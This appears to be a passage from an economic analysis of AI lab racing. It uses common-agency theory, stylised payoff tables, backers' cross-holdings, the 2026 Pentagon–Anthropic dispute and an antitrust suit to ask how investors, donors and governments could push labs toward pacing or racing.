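In the two-party example, for instance, the lab earns 9 instead of 6 if it takes the measured schedule off its list of actions. But the investor and the donor would each lose 3. If both can bid before the lab fixes its list, they will together pay the lab 3 to keep the measured schedule. The outcome is then efficient, but the lab still gets 9. Bergemann and Välimäki also found that the division of the money is unique only if every principal can keep all the value it adds. Here the investor adds 4 and the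 donor 3, but only 4 remains for the two of them, so the theory doesn't determine how much each pays.

This kind of efficiency requires everyone with a stake in the later decision to be present for the earlier one. Long computing contracts are a likely place for it to fail. Suppose a race needs chips that cost 4, the measured schedule needs chips that cost 2, and a hold needs none. If the lab buys chips as it goes, the donor has to pay only 1 for the measured schedule, because racing would cost the lab 2 more in chips. If the lab has already committed to buying chips that cost 4 and can't resell them, racing costs nothing extra and the donor has to pay 3. A donor with a budget of 2 could therefore have prevented the race before the lab signed the contract, but not afterwards.

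If the donor can pay the 3, the contract leaves the investor 2 better off and the lab 2 worse off. The investor could compensate the lab for signing, and the chip supplier would contribute because it sells more chips. The donor loses 2 and would have paid to stop the contract, but may not have known about it.

Anthropic's minimum purchases from its cloud partners could work this way, because much of the capacity is for models it hasn't built yet. The effect would be weaker if the lab had other good uses for the chips. In the example, if the lab could get full value from every spare chip, the donor's price would fall back to 1.

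## Rival labs and backers that invest in more than one

A donor that pays one lab to slow down may get little for its money if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. Even if two labs each reach an efficient bargain with their own backers, the result can be a race that leaves everyone in both groups worse off.

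### Two labs with separate backers

Labs A and B can each pace or race. Pacing means developing the next model with full testing. Each lab and its backers form a group. The table shows what each group earns, again in units of $100 million.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 5 for each group | 0 for A's group, 8 for B's |
| Lab A races | 8 for A's group, 0 for B's | 2 for each group |

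If B paces, A's group earns 8 by racing and 5 by pacing. If B races, A's group earns 2 by racing and nothing by pacing. Each group therefore does better when its own lab races, whatever the other lab does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs race and the two groups earn a total of 4 instead of the 10 they would earn if both labs paced.

Suppose one of the groups consists of an investor, a donor and lab A, which cares only about money. While lab B paces, the investor values A's racing at 8 and its pacing at 2, and the donor values A's pacing at 3. The investor gets A to race by paying 3. Once B races, restraint by A no longer makes the world safer, so the donor stops bidding. The investor now values A's racing at only 2, but gets it without paying.

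In equilibrium, both labs race and nobody pays them. Each donor would have paid up to 3 if the other lab had been pacing, so the lack of payments doesn't show that the donors never cared about safety. Better bargaining inside each group would not help, because each group already wants to race.

### When backers can pay both labs

In *Games Played through Agents*, Prat and Rustichini (2001) let every principal make offers to every agent. A principal's payoff can depend on what all the agents do, but each payment depends only on the action of the agent who receives it. Agents care only about their own action and income.

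If each lab's backers act as one principal, racing without payments is no longer an equilibrium. Lab A's backers could raise their own payoff from 2 to 8 by paying lab B a cent to pace. B's backers would have to respond, and in the equilibrium both labs pace. Each lab's own backers offer it 3 to race, so the other lab's backers pay it at least 3 to pace.

The backers then keep 5 − 3 = 2, the same as they had in the race, so the labs get the whole gain of 6. In other equilibria the payments are as high as 5 and the backers keep nothing. Such payments would also be legally risky. Drug companies have paid makers of generic drugs to stay off the market, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that these deals can violate antitrust law.

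To find out when competing offers lead to efficiency, Prat and Rustichini relax the definition of a truthful equilibrium. In a weakly truthful equilibrium, no principal would prefer a different combination of actions at the prices it has itself offered. If the agents choose actions ŝ and tᵢ(s) is the total that principal i would pay for combination s, this means

gᵢ(ŝ) − tᵢ(ŝ) ≥ gᵢ(s) − tᵢ(s) for every s.

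Adding these inequalities to the ones that describe the agents' choices makes the payments cancel, which proves that ŝ has the highest joint surplus. Such an equilibrium always exists with one lab, but may not exist with several labs and several principals.

In a simple example, a donor gains 10 if both labs pace and nothing otherwise, while an investor gains 6 if at least one lab races. The labs care only about money. Joint surplus is higher when both labs pace, but the investor needs to win over only one of them. To prevent that, the donor would have to pay each lab at least 6, for a total of at least 12, which is more than the 10 it gains from joint pacing.

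This game fails a condition called balancedness, which compares what the principals would gain and lose by moving away from the efficient outcome, counting each lab's change of action equally for every principal. The donor loses 10 if both labs switch to racing. The investor gains 6 if A alone switches and another 6 if B alone switches. These gains add up to 12, which is more than the donor's loss of 10, so the game is not balanced. Prat and Rustichini prove that a weakly truthful equilibrium exists exactly when no comparison of this kind shows gains larger than losses.

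No fixed set of offers is stable in this example, so the donor and the investor have to randomise. Extending a formula in the paper to these numbers gives an equilibrium in which one lab races about 44% of the time. The donor gains nothing on average, partly because it often pays one lab to pace while the other races. Prat and Rustichini show that contracts that pay only if both labs pace don't restore efficiency either.

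With two labs, the donor needs to value joint restraint at least twice as much as the investor values having one lab race. By the same reasoning, with five labs the donor would need to value it five times as much. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the whole industry to slow down, because an opponent needs only the lab that is cheapest to win over.

The outlook is better if one lab's restraint has value even when its rivals show none. Prat and Rustichini prove that an efficient equilibrium exists if the labs can vary their pace continuously and everybody's payoffs show diminishing returns. These conditions may roughly hold for a donor worried about the total number of accidents, but they don't hold for one worried about the first release of a dangerous capability.

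### Contracts that affect outsiders

A single backer that deals with both labs can also fail to produce an efficient outcome. Prat and Rustichini report that Ilya Segal showed one principal can always reach an efficient equilibrium with several agents if the agents don't directly affect one another. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) also explains why outcomes can be inefficient when they do.

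Whether a principal trades too much or too little with several agents depends on how its contracts with some agents affect those that refuse to sign. If the contracts make refusal more attractive, the principal has to pay more for each signature and trades too little. It trades too much if they make refusal less attractive, because agents then accept less to sign.

A government that pays labs to pace is in the first position. Its deal with B makes a deal with A more expensive. Once B has agreed to pace, A's group can earn 8 by refusing, so the government has to make up the difference between 8 and 5.

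A chip supplier, by contrast, can profit from the race. Suppose racing requires chips that only one company sells. If B buys them, A's group gets 2 before paying for the chips if it also buys, and nothing if it doesn't. The same is true for B's group if A buys, so the supplier can charge each group almost 2 and both will buy. The groups end up with almost nothing, though they would have had 10 between them if neither had bought. The supplier might earn even more by auctioning an exclusive right to race, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells to all the large American labs.

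### What it costs to stop the race

To make pacing the best choice whatever the rival does, a reward must be worth 3 if the rival paces, to match the gain from racing alone, and 2 if the rival races. When both labs pace, a government offering these rewards spends 6, which is as much as the two groups together gain from avoiding the race. So the government would have to value pacing for other reasons, such as public safety.

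A fine just above 3 for racing has the same effect and costs nothing if both labs obey. The government could also charge each group a fixed 3 and use the money to reward pacing, which is equivalent to a fine.

A government could instead offer a contract that takes effect only if both labs sign. If either refuses, the contract lapses and both race, so a lab can't refuse and still benefit from its rival's restraint. Each group gets 5 if both labs sign and 2 if they race, so it would pay up to 3 to join. The government could therefore collect 6 for organising the agreement, whereas separate rewards would cost it 6.

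| Remedy | Each group ends up with | Government's cost when both pace | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 3 for pacing | 8 | 6 | Money and a way to verify pacing |
| Fine just above 3 for racing | 5 | 0 | Power over both labs |
| Contract that needs both signatures | 2 to 5, depending on the fee | 0, or a gain of up to 6 | Enforcement and permission under antitrust law |
| Backers pay the rival's lab 3 to pace | 5 (2 for the backers and 3 for the lab) | 0 | Permission under antitrust law |

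The fine seems best in theory, but a government may not have power over both labs. If it could fine only A, A would pace and B would race. The payoff to A's group would fall from 2 to 0, while the payoff to B's group would rise from 2 to 8, so A's investors would have good reason to lobby against the fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same difficulty between countries, which may hesitate to adopt measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries won't do the same.

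### Firms with stakes in rival labs

The two-lab example keeps the backers separate, but several of the largest real backers have money in more than one lab.

| Firm | Frontier labs it owns or has invested in | What it sells to labs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic and OpenAI | Cloud services and its own chips |
| Microsoft | OpenAI and Anthropic | Cloud services |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Chips |
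| Google | Google DeepMind, which it owns outright, and Anthropic | Cloud services and its own chips |

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and a few weeks later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia joined that deal with up to $10 billion and committed $30 billion to OpenAI in February 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, a rival developer that makes the Grok models, rents computing power to Anthropic.

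A backer with stakes in both labs takes into account some of the harm that one does to the other. The next table shows how large its stake in the rival must be to change its choice for its main lab. Each cell is the sum of the main group's earnings and the backer's share of the rival's earnings.

| Stake in the rival, per dollar of stake in the main lab | If the rival paces: pace or race | If the rival races: pace or race | Best choice |
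|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or 8 | 0 or 2 | Always race |
| 0.15 | 5.75 or 8 | 1.2 or 2.3 | Always race |
| 0.40 | 7 or 8 | 3.2 or 2.8 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| 0.70 | 8.5 or 8 | 5.6 or 3.4 | Always pace |

Google is in the second row because it owns all of its own lab and at most 14.99% of Anthropic. If the example's numbers were right, a backer would be willing to join a rival in slowing down only when its second stake was at least 60% as large as its first, so Google's stake in Anthropic would be far too small to make it slow down.

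Amazon's stakes are even less balanced. At the end of September 2026, its Anthropic holdings were worth about 16 times the price of its first batch of OpenAI shares. An owner with such unequal stakes would most want Anthropic to race while OpenAI paces. Owning shares in two labs makes a backer neutral between them only if the backer has about as much to lose in each.

### Sales of chips and cloud services

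Suppliers also profit directly from a race. Suppose a company owns 10% of each group and earns an additional profit on every lab that races. If both labs race instead of pacing, its shares lose 0.6 in value. The company gains overall if the race adds more than 0.3 to its profit from each lab, so even a modest profit on chips can outweigh the effect of a small stake.

Nvidia is probably in this position. Its revenue in the year to January 2026 was above $200 billion, more than five times the $40 billion it pledged to OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Most of that revenue came from data-centre chips. The stakes may now be worth more than they cost, but Nvidia would prefer to sell fewer chips only if it expected a very damaging race.

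Amazon, by contrast, could lose more from a race that seriously hurt Anthropic than it earned from selling the extra computing. Anthropic's minimum purchases and OpenAI's contracts with Amazon come to about $248 billion over several years. If a third of that were profit, roughly the margin of Amazon's cloud business in 2025, Amazon would earn about $83 billion, or 35% of the value of its Anthropic holdings.

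Investors value Anthropic for its expected growth, so a general slowdown in AI might reduce the value of Amazon's stake as well as Amazon's own sales. Amazon may have enough at stake to care how the race between labs ends, but there is no public sign that it has tried to slow the race.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have mostly studied common ownership by investment funds that own shares in competing companies. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership made US airline tickets 3% to 7% more expensive. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the data and attributed the correlation to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned the airlines. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson found that breakfast cereal prices did not fit the theory that companies compete less when they share owners.

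Drug development is a closer comparison because the companies compete over what to develop and when. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol found that a generic manufacturer is less likely to enter a market when it shares more owners with the maker of the original drug. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied pharmaceutical start-ups that shared a venture capital investor. The investor tended to hold back the lagging start-up's projects and withhold funding from it.

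The start-up study suggests that a shared backer can influence the pace of research, but it may be a poor guide to AI safety. Holding back the company in second place saves the investor money without necessarily slowing the leader, which is usually the first to reach a dangerous capability. Venture capitalists also tend to have board seats and control over the next round of funding, whereas Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and Anthropic can raise money from the public once it is listed.

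Shared ownership probably reduces competition between rival labs only slightly, if at all. The evidence for any reduction is disputed, the backers hold unequal stakes in the labs, and at least one shared backer earns far more from selling chips than it could expect to earn from the labs' restraint.

### Where principals would enter the 2026 race models

Four papers from 2026 model the race itself in more detail than the two-lab example, but none of them includes competing backers.

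*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety reduces the risk that the winning system causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explained in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

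In this model, backers would supply the firms' resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI. The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, and when there are few firms, more money can make the race safer. A donor's grant reserved for safety might achieve little if the lab responded by moving its own money from safety to speed.

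They also find that a firm can benefit from a believable commitment to go slowly, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. A backer could supply that commitment by publicly promising its lab a large payment for pacing, provided the promise is hard to renegotiate. In the two-lab example, this would not slow B, because B's best response to a pacing rival is to race. Whether paying one lab is a good use of a donor's money therefore depends on how that lab's rivals would respond, and the two models differ on this.

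In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, and the risk of disaster appears when the most capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which strategies depend on the current state of the race. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium if the danger is low, and pacing is the only one if it is high. In between, either can happen. Faster progress on safety favours pacing but does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

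Their formulas give a rough estimate of how much danger profit-maximising firms would accept. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and profits grow at 20% a year if both race. Two evenly matched firms then prefer pacing together to racing forever only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Principals would affect this choice by changing how much each advance is worth to a lab. For example, if an investor's offers raised the growth rate to 30%, the threshold would rise to about 15%.

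Restraint is harder to sustain in this model when labs can hide their progress. Suppose the two labs in the example repeat their choice with each generation of models and respond to a breach by racing from then on. If each lab notices a breach within one generation, pacing can last when the chance of another round is at least 50%. If noticing takes two generations, the chance has to be at least 71%, because the cheater earns 8 twice before the other lab starts racing. A donor might therefore do more for pacing by funding mutual inspection than by paying either lab to slow down.

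Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms deciding when to release a technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release now and gain a larger market share, or wait and run an imperfect test. Competition can cause a race to the bottom, which is more likely when the firms' technologies have similar flaws. If tests are poor, each firm may instead wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

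Choi and colleagues find that better safety tests can make a race to the bottom either more or less likely, which should worry donors who pay for such tests. The other ways principals could act are more straightforward. An investor could increase the reward for being first, and a government could increase the share of the damage that a firm has to pay for.

A backer that controlled both firms would choose the timing that maximises their combined profit, which removes the distortion caused by competition. That timing would be right for society only if the ratio of the harm a firm doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equalled the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. For example, if a firm paid for a tenth of the harm it caused, consumers would have to gain nine times its profit.

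*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the hurdle to racing into three parts, due to discounting, the hazard each lab imposes on the others, and the contest between labs. A shared owner of two labs would mainly affect the last two parts, since it would bear losses at both labs and gain nothing when one merely overtakes the other.

### A principal that can turn to another lab

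In Bernheim and Whinston's model, a principal can't hire someone else when the agent refuses its terms, but the Pentagon had other suppliers during its dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree.

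Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the contract allowed all lawful uses but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

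Competition between labs can create a second prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a contract is worth 4 to a lab, and dropping a restriction lowers the winner's payoff by 1 through regret or damage to its reputation. If two labs both keep the restriction, each has an even chance of the contract and expects 2. If only one drops it, that lab wins the contract and gets 3, while the other gets nothing. If both drop it, each expects 1.5. Both therefore drop it, although they would have been better off if both had kept it.

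Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab doesn't always follow this logic. The contract was tiny next to Anthropic's revenue, but the company stood to lose more than that. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

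The refusal is therefore some evidence that Anthropic's leaders strongly opposed those two uses. It may also have earned the company goodwill, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. It is less informative about racing, because the dispute was over what the military could do with a model, not how fast Anthropic should build the next one.

The Pentagon's conduct suggests that other labs were imperfect substitutes for Anthropic. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. After the ban, officials kept negotiating with Anthropic and required it to continue providing Claude for up to six months. A buyer that could easily switch suppliers would have had little reason to do any of this.

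The difference between withdrawing an offer and imposing a penalty is important in common agency, and the courts have had to draw it too. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but held that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

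Anthropic has so far lost a parallel case under a different statute. The federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation and upheld it on September 25, by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

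If the designation survives, a government will be able to punish a lab for the terms it sets, even when another lab can do the work. Labs would then have more reason to give in, whether the government wanted fewer restrictions or more safety testing. Employees of rival labs OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests they saw a common interest.

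### The calls to slow down and the antitrust suit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing the development of new capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said the same day that they agreed. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

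In the two-lab example, both groups gain from mutual restraint, so both would be expected to call for it. A lab gives up nothing by supporting restraint publicly, and even one that meant to race would want its rival to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up. Critics suspect that leading companies support regulation because it would protect them from new competitors.

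Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

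American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, but allows them to reach the same decision separately. Legality may therefore depend largely on whether four public statements amount to an agreement. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work could begin without one.

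The subscribers have a valid point, which the two-lab example leaves out. Pacing raises the two groups' total from 4 to 10, but subscribers aren't in either group. If a race gave them better models worth more than 6 in total, and harmed nobody else, pacing would be a cartel that made the world poorer. If the race also exposed the public to damage of 20, pacing would be better for society even after counting the subscribers' loss. The example can't settle the dispute because it omits these outside effects, which the two sides disagree about.

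A government fine or safety rule would make a private agreement unnecessary, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for one. Investors would also find it harder to undo than a private agreement. The executives who endorsed pacing did not commit their companies' backers to it. If both labs in the example promised to pace, each lab's backers would still gain 3 by getting it to break the promise, and they could offer the lab part of that gain. Google's $30 billion for Anthropic still depends on revenue, and no known clause extends the deadline if Anthropic slows down for safety.
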